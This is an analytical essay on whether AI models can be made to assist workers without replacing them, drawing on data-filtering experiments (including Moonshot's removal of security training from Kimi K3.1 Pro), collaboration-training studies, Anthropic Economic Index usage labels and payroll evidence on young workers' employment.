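(81.0 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 47.7 / 57.2 ≈ 83%

Measuring in percentage points slightly understates the effect of the cuts, because the score without them was already close to the maximum. The released model failed twice as many tasks as the version without the cuts. Most of the improvement still remained, whether measured in percentage points or on an S-shaped curve like the one behind Epoch AI's capability index, where each further step towards 100% requires a larger gain in ability. On that curve, about 73% of the improvement remained.

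Other tests show a similar improvement over K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Between K3 and the released K3.1 Pro, the score rose from 58% to 95% on one security test and from 41% to 64% on the firm's broader index of security skills. The model's other gains were very uneven. Its score rose from 13% to 67% on long programming tasks carried out through a command line, but only from 47% to 52% on very hard academic questions and from 23% to 25% in physics. It improved most at work that involves running tools, reading the results and trying again, which is also how someone develops an attack.

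The case is good evidence that training in general programming makes a model better at hacking. It is close to the experiment that would settle where Mythos Preview's security skills came from, and it somewhat supports Anthropic's explanation. But it does not show that hacking ability would appear in a model that had never trained on security. K3.1 Pro started from K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and Moonshot removed material only from the later training. The original pretraining text presumably included a lot about software flaws. Some of the programming tasks that Moonshot kept may also have given the model good practice in skills that attackers use.

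Maier's statement that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose is only partly right, because Moonshot's reinforcement learning had included security tasks. Those tasks and the other security material contributed about 17% of the percentage-point gain, so the developer had some control over how good the model became at hacking.

Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing an open-weight model that extended what AI could do in cyberattacks, not to achieve a low score, and it argued that defenders also benefit from such skills. On the company's own test, K3.1 Pro scored above DeepSeek's model before the cuts and below it afterward. Stricter cuts might have removed more of the ability, but it is unknown how much they would have weakened the model's programming. Comparing both versions' scores on ordinary software work would show how much the actual cuts weakened it.

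### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

A fact about a particular virus appears in few documents, and a model that has not read them usually cannot work it out. A developer who removes those documents from the training data can therefore keep the model from learning the fact while leaving nearly everything else it learns intact. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why their filter worked. It also fits Michaud and colleagues' theory that models learn many separate skills, since removing the text that calls for a rare skill would have little effect on the others.

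General skills are different in both respects. Almost every document gives some practice in following an argument or keeping track of who did what, so no small set of documents contains those skills. A model can also build a skill from other skills. Someone who can read unfamiliar code, guess where it might fail, write a test and interpret the result can do much of what an attacker does without having read about attacks. Moonshot could not have removed those underlying skills without giving up much of K3.1 Pro's programming ability.

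Medicine lies somewhere between the two. Rathi and Radford's experiment shows that a filter can remove a whole profession's knowledge, at least from a small model. But their models could not reason well enough to work out a diagnosis from general biology, even if they had kept all the biology they needed. A much larger model might, especially if it could look things up, so the results on medicine may not apply to frontier models, even though filtering became more effective as the models grew.

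Tendencies are also hard to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues found that models other researchers had trained without toxic text did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered models. Other studies had found that such filtering sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because a model needs precise knowledge to describe a laboratory technique but no special knowledge to be rude. By the same reasoning, a filter would be a poor way to change whether a model finishes a task alone or hands it back, since neither habit depends on particular facts.

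Clark made a related point on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast in June 2026 (published by The Transcript Desk as *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*). He said that the properties of AI systems that matter for national security are "intertwined" with the economically valuable ones. Governments usually deal with technologies where the two are separate. A jet engine can go into an airliner or a missile, and officials can treat the two products differently. In a general-purpose model, the ability to repair software and the ability to attack it are in the same weights.

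The evidence supports Clark most strongly on software, where finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. It supports him less on biology, which he also mentioned. A model can lose much of its specialised knowledge about pathogens and remain useful to most office workers, though less so to a vaccine researcher. Clark favoured controlling who may use the most powerful biological models, which would keep the knowledge available to drug companies.

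### What would it take to stop a model replacing a paralegal?

A paralegal finds cases and statutes, summarises documents, checks citations, drafts routine filings, organises evidence and tracks deadlines. A developer that wanted to keep its model from taking over this job could begin by filtering legal material out of the training data. Judging by the experiment on medicine, the model might then have very little legal knowledge of its own and perform somewhat worse in neighbouring subjects.

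Filtering legal texts out of a model's training data would not protect paralegals' jobs for long, because a law firm could connect the model to a legal database. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage that contained the answer to each question, the models answered well. Circuit breaking did prevent models from using such passages, but it would be self-defeating here, because paralegals also want a model that can read statutes. The cost of materials would not stop anyone from teaching an open-weight model the law again either, because governments and courts publish enormous quantities of statutes and judgments, whereas information on dangerous pathogens is scarce and expensive to compile.

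The developer would therefore have to remove the skills that make legal information useful, such as reading closely, comparing two accounts of the same event, summarising and writing formal prose. Nobody has shown how to do this without ruining the model for nearly everyone. Even if somebody could, the paralegal would lose the help too, because a model that cannot draft a filing from the facts of a case cannot properly check the paralegal's draft against them. The model might still be able to correct spelling and lay out a table of contents.

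Removing only the legal knowledge would at least leave a tool that favours people with that knowledge. A paralegal could tell the model which rule applies and notice when it misread one, whereas a client with no legal training could do neither. A good database would reduce this advantage but probably not eliminate it, because someone still has to know what to search for and whether the result is relevant.

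The ability to work for hours without supervision is a more promising target, because an employer who wants a finished case file by morning needs it more than a paralegal who directs the model one step at a time. But this ability is not tied to a subject that a filter could detect, and practice at long tasks in one field can improve it in another. Mehta and colleagues found that practice on office work made a model better at software projects. To limit the ability, a developer would have to give up some of the training that makes its model useful for programming, one of the most valuable services it sells.

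## Can a model be made better at assisting people without becoming better at replacing them?

The identity argument, that helping with a task is part of doing it, supports the fourth premise of the steering argument. A model has to know a good deal about drafting contracts to help a lawyer draft one, and it has to know roughly what the correct version of a spreadsheet would look like to find a mistake in it. If the identity argument is right, any change that makes a model a better assistant also makes it a better replacement.

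Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, calls the choice between agents that automate jobs and tools that assist people a "false choice". It argues that AI assists workers only while its abilities are limited, and predicts that systems that fully replace workers will be far more competitive in the long run. Drago, who co-founded a company called Workshop Labs, quotes this view in *Technocalvinism* and disputes it, replying that investors and researchers can choose to develop assisting tools first, as governments once chose to subsidise renewable energy. That may be true, but people's ability to choose which tools to build doesn't show whether those tools need different abilities.

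### A task with twenty steps

Suppose that a task has 20 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. The model gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, and a person checks every step and corrects a fixed share of the errors. Then

chance of success = (1 − error rate per step × share of errors the person misses)²⁰

The model succeeds about 67% of the time when nobody checks its work. A person who catches four out of five errors raises that to 92%. If the next version gets 99.6% of steps right, it reaches 92% without help.

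| Model's accuracy per step | Errors the person catches | Model alone | Model and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 80% | 67% | 92% |
| 99.6% | 80% | 92% | 98% |
| 98% | 95% | 67% | 98% |

The model in the second row is only more accurate at the same steps than the one in the first, but this turns it from an assistant into a possible replacement. If a failed task costs an employer $1,000, having a person check the work saves about $255 per task with the first model and $61 with the second. If the checking costs $100 per task, the employer would keep the person with the first model but not with the second.

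Employers can also divide a task between a model and a person. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy reports on a working paper by Neil Thompson, Martin Fleming and others that treats automation as a continuum from none to full. The best level of automation depends partly on how complex the task is. A firm might give the model 15 routine steps, keep a person for the five hardest, and automate those later.

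The bottom row of the table shows how the identity argument could fail. The model is no more accurate than in the first row, but the person catches 19 errors in 20, perhaps because the model shows its work more clearly. Together they do as well as the person paired with the more accurate model, but the model alone still fails a third of the time.

The example overstates the person's contribution, however, because it treats the catch rate as fixed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI systems wears down the skills people need to supervise them, and that current agents do little to support a supervisor's judgement. If the catch rate in the first row fell from 80% to 50%, joint success would drop from 92% to 82%.

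The example also assumes that the person never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Spoiling about one correct step in 60 would cancel the benefit of the errors caught with the first model, and about one in 310 would do so with the second. As models improve, people have to be more careful for their checking to help.

### Good performers can be bad partners

*A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) describes an experiment with CheXpert, an AI tool that reads medical scans. CheXpert was more accurate than two-thirds of the radiologists in the study, but giving them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists often overruled its confident predictions, and they often accepted its uncertain ones when their own judgements were better. The tool offered little to help them decide when to trust it. It also lacked the medical histories and conversations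 that radiologists use in reading a scan, so it could not simply take over the job.

Autor and James Manyika, a Google executive, conclude that a tool that fails to automate a task is also bad for collaboration. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a related result from Bansal and colleagues, who found that making a model as accurate as possible can make a person and the model work together less well, because people find it harder to predict when a very complex model will be wrong.

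These results show that a model can get better at working alone without getting better at helping. To steer AI's economic effects, a developer needs the reverse, a model that gets better at helping without getting better at working alone. Autor and Manyika give an example from aviation that comes closer to this. An autopilot flies the plane, and on Air France Flight 447 in 2009 it disengaged after the airspeed sensors froze, leaving the controls to a startled crew with little recent practice at flying by hand. A heads-up display projects the plane's direction, pitch and speed into the pilot's line of sight and leaves the flying to the pilot. According to Autor and Manyika, airlines have found that planes suffer fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land them with the display than when an automatic system lands them. Engineers can keep improving such a display without bringing it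 closer to replacing a pilot.

Unlike a cockpit display, a language model already has the ability to do the work. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) is therefore a more useful comparison, since it concerns systems that can do the whole task. It used cooperative versions of chess, in which a strong program shares a side with a much weaker one. A conventional engine was a poor partner because it chose its moves without allowing for the weaker player's mistakes. Programs that the researchers built to allow for these mistakes did better in these games than a leading engine based on DeepMind's AlphaZero, although they were weaker at ordinary chess.

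So a model's skill as a partner can rise while its skill at working alone falls, at least in a game. The weaker partners in these experiments were chess engines, which are easier to model than people, and both partners always had the same goal of winning. Anyone who preferred an engine that plays well alone could also still use the ordinary one.

### Unger and Narayanan's research programme

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Gabriel Unger, an economist at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, make the most developed case for treating assistance as a separate technical goal. They accept that automation is sometimes good but argue that AI research devotes too much effort to it, partly for economic reasons and partly because of the culture of computer science. As a result, they say, the field neglects problems that matter only when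 a person takes part in the work.

One of these problems is how to build what they call white-box agents. Most agents today are black boxes because developers judge them by their final output. A white-box agent would show its sources, assumptions, methods, uncertainties and intermediate results. For example, an analyst could see that the agent's sales forecast was based on a recovery in one region, change that assumption and have the agent redo only the steps that depended on it. In the 20-step example, such an agent would raise the person's catch rate.

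Unger and Narayanan think the main obstacle is a lack of data on how people work. A model trained on a thousand finished Renaissance paintings, without the sketches and revisions behind them, may produce a new picture in the same style but can't take anyone through the steps of painting it. Programming is unusual because public code repositories preserve a record of how programmers built and changed their software. Law, medicine and many sciences have no comparable public collection. Unger and Narayanan therefore want to capture these records of how people work, called process traces, in many more occupations.

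Unger and Narayanan support this with a thought experiment about a world without open-source software, in which companies have trained coding agents to output only compiled programs, machine instructions that people can hardly read. Engineers could not inspect or adapt what the agents produced. Unger and Narayanan believe that engineers would find this world dystopian, and that the agents would replace them instead of amplifying their abilities. They want to create an equivalent of source code for other professions.

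The thought experiment does separate a system's ability from the form of its output. Two agents could be equally good at producing working software while only one let an engineer take part. But people may not use the opportunity that readable output gives them. A manager who just wants the program to run can accept the source code without reading it, as long as it passes the tests.

Another problem in the programme is speed. Unger and Narayanan write that if someone left the room for 20 minutes after every question, the other person could at best delegate work to them, not have a conversation. Faster models might allow a closer exchange, with the person correcting each idea as it came up. Speed can conflict with how well a model works alone, because a model that answers at once has less time to reason. An employer who leaves a task running overnight has little need for quick replies. But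 some automation also needs speed, since a system must answer promptly to replace telephone helpline staff.

Other researchers have proposed similar goals. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described a future of "co-superintelligence" between people and AI. Weston and Foerster (2025), writing from Meta, had used the term more narrowly in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They proposed training AI specifically to do AI research with human researchers, from having ideas to running experiments, instead of building systems that improve themselves.

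### Training models for joint work

Developers commonly train models on ratings of single replies. This discourages questions, because a reply that asks what the user means looks less helpful than one that answers. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead rewarded each reply according to how the rest of the conversation would probably go. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, played a user with a particular goal and continued the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply. The reward was

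reward for a reply = average score of the conversations that follow it

where a conversation's score combined success at the user's goal, a penalty for length and another model's rating of how engaging the exchange was.

In one example, the simulated user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model's code also put everything in lower case and removed common words, which the user had not requested, and it failed the tests. The trained model began with questions about such details, and its code passed all the tests.

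Wu and colleagues trained four versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. For comparison, they also tested the original model with and without an instruction to ask follow-up questions. The table gives the results for one of the four trained versions.

| Task, in conversation with a simulated user | Ordinary model | Told to ask questions | Trained to collaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a document (similarity to the intended one, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
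| Writing code (share passing the tests) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Solving mathematics problems (share correct) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The trained model beat the instructed one by an average of 18.5%, although the absolute gains were only two to four points. Wu and colleagues also had 201 real users write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Those who worked with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those with the ordinary one. The instructed model wasted people's time with unnecessary questions, and one participant complained that it asked "the same questions over and over".

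On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the ordinary model, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. It had learned to ask more often and, to a lesser degree, to tell when asking was worthwhile.

Later researchers have varied the reward. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) describes a 36-billion-parameter coding agent that learned to ask about unclear requests. When 33 people with programming experience tried it on real software problems, it asked questions in 98% of cases, against 35% for the comparison models. It generally tied with GPT-5 in head-to-head ratings.

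*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) rewards a coding assistant for increasing how much the person's next actions affect what happens. The assistant estimates this effect without asking the person for feedback or knowing what they are trying to build. It learned to suggest code that programmers were more likely to accept and use, and they preferred it to the comparison assistant.

In October 2026, *Collaborative Theory of Mind* trained models to predict how a user would reply to each draft. On a mathematics task done jointly with a user, this raised final accuracy to 79.6%, from 74.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Users also had to give 8% fewer replies in coding and 17% fewer in writing. Models that predicted replies more accurately gained more from revising their own drafts.

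Such training still seems necessary as models improve generally. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more capable models are not necessarily better collaborators, and that training on preferences between single replies can make them worse ones. It also warns against putting a person into every task, which may only slow the work. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, argues more broadly, on theoretical grounds, that an extremely capable problem-solver is unlikely to cooperate well if it learned to treat the world as fixed, because its own arrival changes how everyone else behaves.

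### New abilities or new habits?

Much of this training appears to change what a model tends to do. In Wu and colleagues' results, telling the ordinary model to ask questions produced about three-fifths of the total gain in writing, nearly half in coding and a quarter in mathematics. The model was already capable of that part of the gain but usually didn't ask questions unless told to. The rest may come from a real capability for collaboration, such as judging when a question is worth the interruption, although a better instruction might have produced more of the gain without training.

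*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* is good evidence for Unger and Narayanan's claim that assistance can improve separately. Its agent solved 71.0% of the software problems, only slightly more than the comparison model, and was trained to find the relevant part of a program instead of solving whole problems. The researchers therefore attribute users' satisfaction mostly to better interaction. A developer can evidently make a model more valuable to its user while barely changing how well it solves problems.

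But none of these methods is designed to remove the model's ability to work alone. A company that licensed the model could tell it to make reasonable assumptions and finish the job or, if the model were open-weight, train it to stop asking questions. The training shifts the balance towards assistance by making joint work more productive, but employers can still automate. Many supporters of pro-worker AI would like a stronger result.

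Better collaboration might even make automation easier, as *Collaborative Theory of Mind* illustrates. A model that correctly predicts a person's objections can make the corrections before they speak. If its predictions kept improving, it would eventually need the person only for decisions it couldn't predict. Researchers count fewer user replies as a success because they save the user time, but fewer replies also mean that the user contributes less.

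The proposal of Kulveit and colleagues would allow a direct test. They argue that benchmarks steer research, and that tests of AI working alone push it towards replacement. They would keep such tests for quick screening, use simulated people to refine designs for collaboration, and reserve studies with real people for systems close to release. Their suggested first experiment uses real problems from open-source software under four conditions:

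- a person working alone;
- an AI system working alone;
- a person and an AI system working together at the same time;
- a person and an AI system taking turns.

Researchers would record how many problems each arrangement solved, how long the work took, and whether people were right to accept or overrule the AI's suggestions. They would also test participants without AI before and after the session to see whether they had learned anything.

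To test the identity argument, researchers could run the experiment on a model before and after training it for collaboration. If the joint scores rose and the solo score did not, the training would have improved only the model's ability to assist. If both rose, the identity argument would look stronger. Researchers would need to keep the participants' experience with AI constant, since Kulveit and colleagues expect people to differ greatly in how well they work with it.

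Such experiments are slow and expensive. Simulated users are cheaper, but Kulveit and colleagues note that they probably understate fatigue, bias and the variety of real people. A model rewarded for working with simulated users may become good at working with someone who never gets tired or bored. The proposal also can't by itself stop a company from publishing excellent joint scores while selling the model mainly for its solo ones.

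### Assistants as a source of training data

Another version of the identity argument applies even if assisting and replacing people require different abilities today. When an expert works with an AI system, the system can record the request, the draft, the expert's corrections and the final result. A developer needs just these materials to train the next model to do the work without the expert. AI companies pay experts to write such material, but an assistant can collect something similar from people whose employers already pay them.

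In the 20-step example, 1,000 tasks would contain about 400 errors, and the person would correct about 320 of them. Each correction shows where the model went wrong and what it should have done. If the model learned from these corrections to avoid every kind of error the person catches, its error rate would fall from 2% to 0.4%. Its accuracy per step would then be 99.6%, the level that made it a possible replacement in the table.

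White-box agents would make this easier, since they break work into steps that people can correct one by one. Unger and Narayanan partly concede the point. They describe "a quiet gold rush" to capture process traces. They include Mercor in it, and also Meta, which they accuse of studying its own employees in order to replace them. They call it a paradox that companies often gather these traces to build more black-box agents, when the traces could also be vital for white-box ones. Since both kinds of agent need the same traces, a company that collects them for collaboration could still use them later to build black-box agents.

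Checking an agent's work produces data in the same way. Another MIT IDE article presents the ideas of Michael Schrage, who wants companies to build checkpoints for human judgement into their use of agents. Companies would then use human review both to govern the agents and to train them. Schrage expects the training to improve collaboration, and some companies may use it for that. Others could use the same reviews to find out which checkpoints they can drop.

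The argument has limits. A record of edits to a contract shows which clause the lawyer changed but may omit the phone call that prompted the change. Corrections also teach a model little about errors the expert overlooks, and in work such as teaching, it may take months to learn whether a decision was right. The employer or developer also needs permission to keep the data and train on it, which depends on contracts and law. And refusing to build assistants would not cut off the supply of training data, because companies already hire experts solely to produce it.

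### Differences that could last

Greater skill cannot fully replace a person's knowledge of what they want. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) relates training for collaboration to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an older mathematical framework in which an assistant tries to satisfy preferences it does not know, so communicating becomes part of the task. Suppose a client is equally likely to want either of two designs. A system that can execute both perfectly but never asks will disappoint the client half the time, and a single question would solve the problem. *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure* (2025) points out that professionals often discover what the problem is only by working on it. In such cases, nobody could have given the system complete instructions at the start.

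This difference protects fewer people than it might seem to. A paralegal also has to ask the lawyer what a filing is for. A model that learned to ask equally good questions could put them to the lawyer directly, and the same ability would then assist the lawyer and replace the paralegal. Training models to ask questions favours the people who decide what the work is for, but it may do nothing for those who carry out their instructions.

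Showing a model's working could also remain useful, but again not only to people. Sources, assumptions and admitted doubts can help a second AI system find errors, as they help a human checker. If that system caught 80% of the errors in the 20-step task, the company would reach its 92% without a human checker. People would keep the advantage only where they knew something the second system did not, or where a law or a customer required a person to take responsibility.

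Autor and Manyika argue for collaboration where full automation is out of reach or where a human expert has to serve as a fail-safe. They see no point in collaborating with a car's automatic transmission. In August 2025 they thought AI would not be ready to take over most expert jobs for most of the next decade. By their reasoning, fewer tasks call for collaboration as models become more reliable.

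A tool's effect on its user's skill is different, because that effect no longer matters to an employer who has replaced the user. A pilot who lands with a heads-up display keeps practising, and Mitchell and colleagues want developers to design agents that counteract the loss of skill in the same way. A developer could reward a model for how well people later perform without it, using tests like those that Kulveit and colleagues propose. Such a model might give a junior accountant a hint about an unexplained difference between two ledgers instead of the finished reconciliation. But the model would need to know accounting to choose a good hint, so it could still do the reconciliation itself, and an employer who wanted the accounts by the evening would probably ask it to.

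## What decides whether the same model assists or replaces workers?

An employer who wants finished accounts and a trainee who wants a hint can use the same model, so the difference between the two cases must lie largely outside it. It may come from the task, the product built around the model, or the way a company organises its work. Researchers can look for these influences in systems people already use, where the model is much the same and the setting varies. A leading source of evidence is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude.

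### What the labels count

Anthropic uses a model to read and label samples of conversations, so its researchers see totals instead of private text. In the index's March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sorts conversations into five types and groups these under automation or augmentation.

| Type | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | hands over a whole task, such as translating a document | automation |
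| Feedback loop | hands over a task and comments on the result | automation |
| Task iteration | works on the task with Claude over several turns | augmentation |
| Validation | asks Claude to check the user's own work | augmentation |
| Learning | asks Claude to explain something | augmentation |

A feedback loop and task iteration differ only slightly. Someone who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual counts as automating, although many people would call that working together.

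The labels also describe conversations rather than jobs. In *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, Neely (2026) describes a company that decided it did not need junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to query its databases themselves. An executive who refines a query with Claude over several turns would count as augmented. The data would not include the analyst the company did not hire, so hiring could fall even if the share of augmentation is high.

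### Chat and programmatic use

In Claude's chat product, the balance between automation and augmentation has shifted back and forth. According to Briefly's *Anthropic Economic Index*, directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% over the eight months covered by the first three editions, and automation overtook augmentation for the first time in the September 2025 edition. Augmentation led again in November 2025 (52% to 45%) and February 2026 (53% to 44%), according to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026).

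Businesses mostly reach Claude through the API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to the model. Anthropic's September 2025 edition put automation at 77% of business use through the API, compared with about 50% in chat. The March 2026 edition reports that API automation "decreased sharply", but its main text gives no figure. Augmentation in the same traffic rose only slightly, so the share of requests that fit neither label must have grown. The drop in automation may have more to do with labelling than with behaviour. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accounts for a growing part of API traffic. It splits each job into many small requests, and a single request may not show who is directing the job. Meanwhile, two heavily automated uses, sales outreach and market trading, at least doubled their shares of API traffic in three months.

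The gap between chat and the API is not a pure effect of the product, because different customers bring different tasks. Suppose that people automate 90% of routine tasks and 40% of open-ended ones, whichever way they reach the model. If routine tasks make up 20% of chat use and 74% of API use, then

chat: 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 40% = 50%

API: 0.74 × 90% + 0.26 × 40% ≈ 77%

These invented proportions reproduce the whole gap even though the product has no effect. The real mix of tasks differed in the September 2025 data, with more coding and office administration in the API and more education and writing in chat. API requests also often come from software, with no person taking part in the exchange. A program that forwards every customer complaint to Claude cannot discuss the answer, so some of the difference comes from how the business set up the program.

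### The same work in two products

The newest edition, from June 2026, comes closer to separating the product from the task. Anthropic (2026) uses a model to rate how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5, and compares Claude Code with ordinary chat and with Cowork, an agent for office work. This edition gives no overall split between automation and augmentation.

Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and the average difference was 0.37 points. About a third of the difference came from a different mix of outputs, and the rest came from people delegating more of the same kind of work. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so had one human prompt.

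Claude Code users also choose stronger models more often. Opus, the most capable class in the comparison, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only conversations with Sonnet, a cheaper class of model, a difference of 0.26 points between the products remained, so the product seems to matter more than the model. Even if assisting and replacing workers draw on the same abilities, and a developer cannot separate the two inside the model, it can still design a product that encourages one or the other.

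However, the comparison does not control for differences between users. Someone who opens a programming agent to write a blog post has probably already decided to hand the job over. Even users doing similar work differ in how much they automate. In a survey that Anthropic linked to usage records, women's automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's after controlling for occupation, although women made up only 12% of the sample. Anthropic had earlier found that people in lower-income economies automate more than others, even after adjusting for the mix of tasks.

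A change to the product offers a better test, because researchers can follow the same people through it. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* announces the merger of the two products and invites customers to hand over the task and let Claude do the work. If people who had only used chat began delegating more after the merger, with no change in their tasks or the model, the design would be the likely cause. Anthropic introduced the merged product first to subscribers on two paid plans, so customers on other plans could serve as an imperfect comparison group.

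### Who gets good results

In the March edition, Anthropic compares the success rates of experienced and new users, not of automated and collaborative conversations. People who had signed up at least six months earlier iterated more with Claude and gave fewer directives, which counts against Anthropic's suggestion a year earlier that experienced users would automate more. Their conversations also succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, or 3 points more often among people doing the same narrowly defined task. But Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it before they could count as experienced.

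The differences are larger in programming with agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A model rated each user's expertise in their task. An accountant who had never used Python could rate as an expert by telling Claude exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts had to enforce.

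Among sessions of similar kind and value, novices reached "verified success" in 15%, and users at the intermediate level or above in 28 to 33%. A session counted only if the model judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. When sessions ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5 to 7% of everyone else's.

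Experts also delegated more with each prompt, typically setting off 12 actions by Claude, compared with about five for novices. People can therefore contribute expertise while handing work over, because someone who knows exactly what they want can leave more of the work to the agent. Knowing how to program mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

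The estimated market value of the average task rose by 27% over the period, but this is a trend over time, not a measured effect of expertise. The expertise ratings also have a weakness, because they come from the same transcripts as the outcomes. A user who asks for precise tests will look more expert and will also leave more of the evidence that verification requires. When partial success also counts, the gap is narrower, with novices at 77% and the others at 91 to 92%.

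Beginners sometimes gain more from AI than experts do. State of AI summarises a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 customer-support agents, whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The productivity of the newest agents rose by 34%, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. The assistant gave beginners access to what good agents already knew about a narrow range of problems. Users of a coding agent must decide what to build, so those who know what to build benefit more. Both studies cover people already doing the work, and neither measures how many of them an employer will want.

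### Young workers where use is automating

To see what has happened to employment, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, an American payroll company. Their sample follows a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could take on. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Compared with keeping pace, that is a shortfall of

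1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

The same measure was 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, but young people already in those occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then took each occupation's automation and augmentation measures from the Economic Index and estimated, for each age group,

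change in employment = constant + a × automation + b × augmentation + c × overall use

The table shows how many percentage points employment changed for each additional standard deviation of automation or augmentation. A standard deviation measures how widely occupations differ on each of these.

| Age | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 (not significant) |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 (not significant) |
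| 41–49 | −0.8 (not significant) | +2.4 |

With newer editions of the index, which include API traffic, the figure for automation among the youngest workers was −8.4. So the declines are concentrated where AI is used to automate work, and augmentation goes with modest growth among older workers.

The index describes occupations rather than employers' choices. It shows how Claude users in general handle a bookkeeper's tasks, for example, so two firms that employ bookkeepers and use AI in opposite ways would get the same score. If users automate a bookkeeper's tasks more than a teacher's, the reason may be that bookkeeping is easier to specify and check. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, and complements knowledge that comes from practice.

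Education is the most serious alternative explanation. Among the youngest workers, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for each occupation's share of graduates reduced the gap to 9 points, which was only borderline significant. The researchers respond that education may be part of how AI affects employment, since formal schooling teaches the kind of knowledge that AI reproduces best. The estimates by type of AI use do not include this control, so they might also shrink if it were added.

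The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. Employment in the most exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, and its relative decline began in 2020, before ChatGPT. Of the roughly 30 points it lost from that peak, 13 reversed the boom and 17 took it below its earlier level. The pattern is also weaker in a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, where the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data. However, the two sources nearly agree for professional, information and financial services.

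Other researchers' results are mixed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites similar findings on junior employment by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger. Tucker found broadly consistent patterns in government administrative records. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much of the link with AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this in the payroll data. TechInformed reports that Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment in exposed occupations, but tentative signs of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25. These findings can all be true because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so a fall in their hiring barely changes the total.

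Data from another developer support part of the result. Employment of the youngest workers still fell by 10 to 13% in the most exposed fifth of occupations when Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by five other measures of exposure, including one based on conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, so the pattern is not limited to Claude's users. But they used the Microsoft data only to measure exposure, and the contrast between automating and augmenting use depends on Anthropic's labels alone.

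### Similar tools, different employers

An experiment could settle how much employers decide whether a model assists or replaces workers. Researchers would give the same model to similar firms and randomly assign some to reorganise work around their staff and others to use the model instead of hiring. The nearest existing evidence comes from 66 interviews that researchers conducted for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) at 58 American companies that use Claude. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, points out that the researchers chose the companies for variety and not to represent the economy. Anthropic was also interviewing its own customers.

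About two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and most of those expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026) also reports that nine companies had cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services, while only two had eliminated positions and dismissed people.

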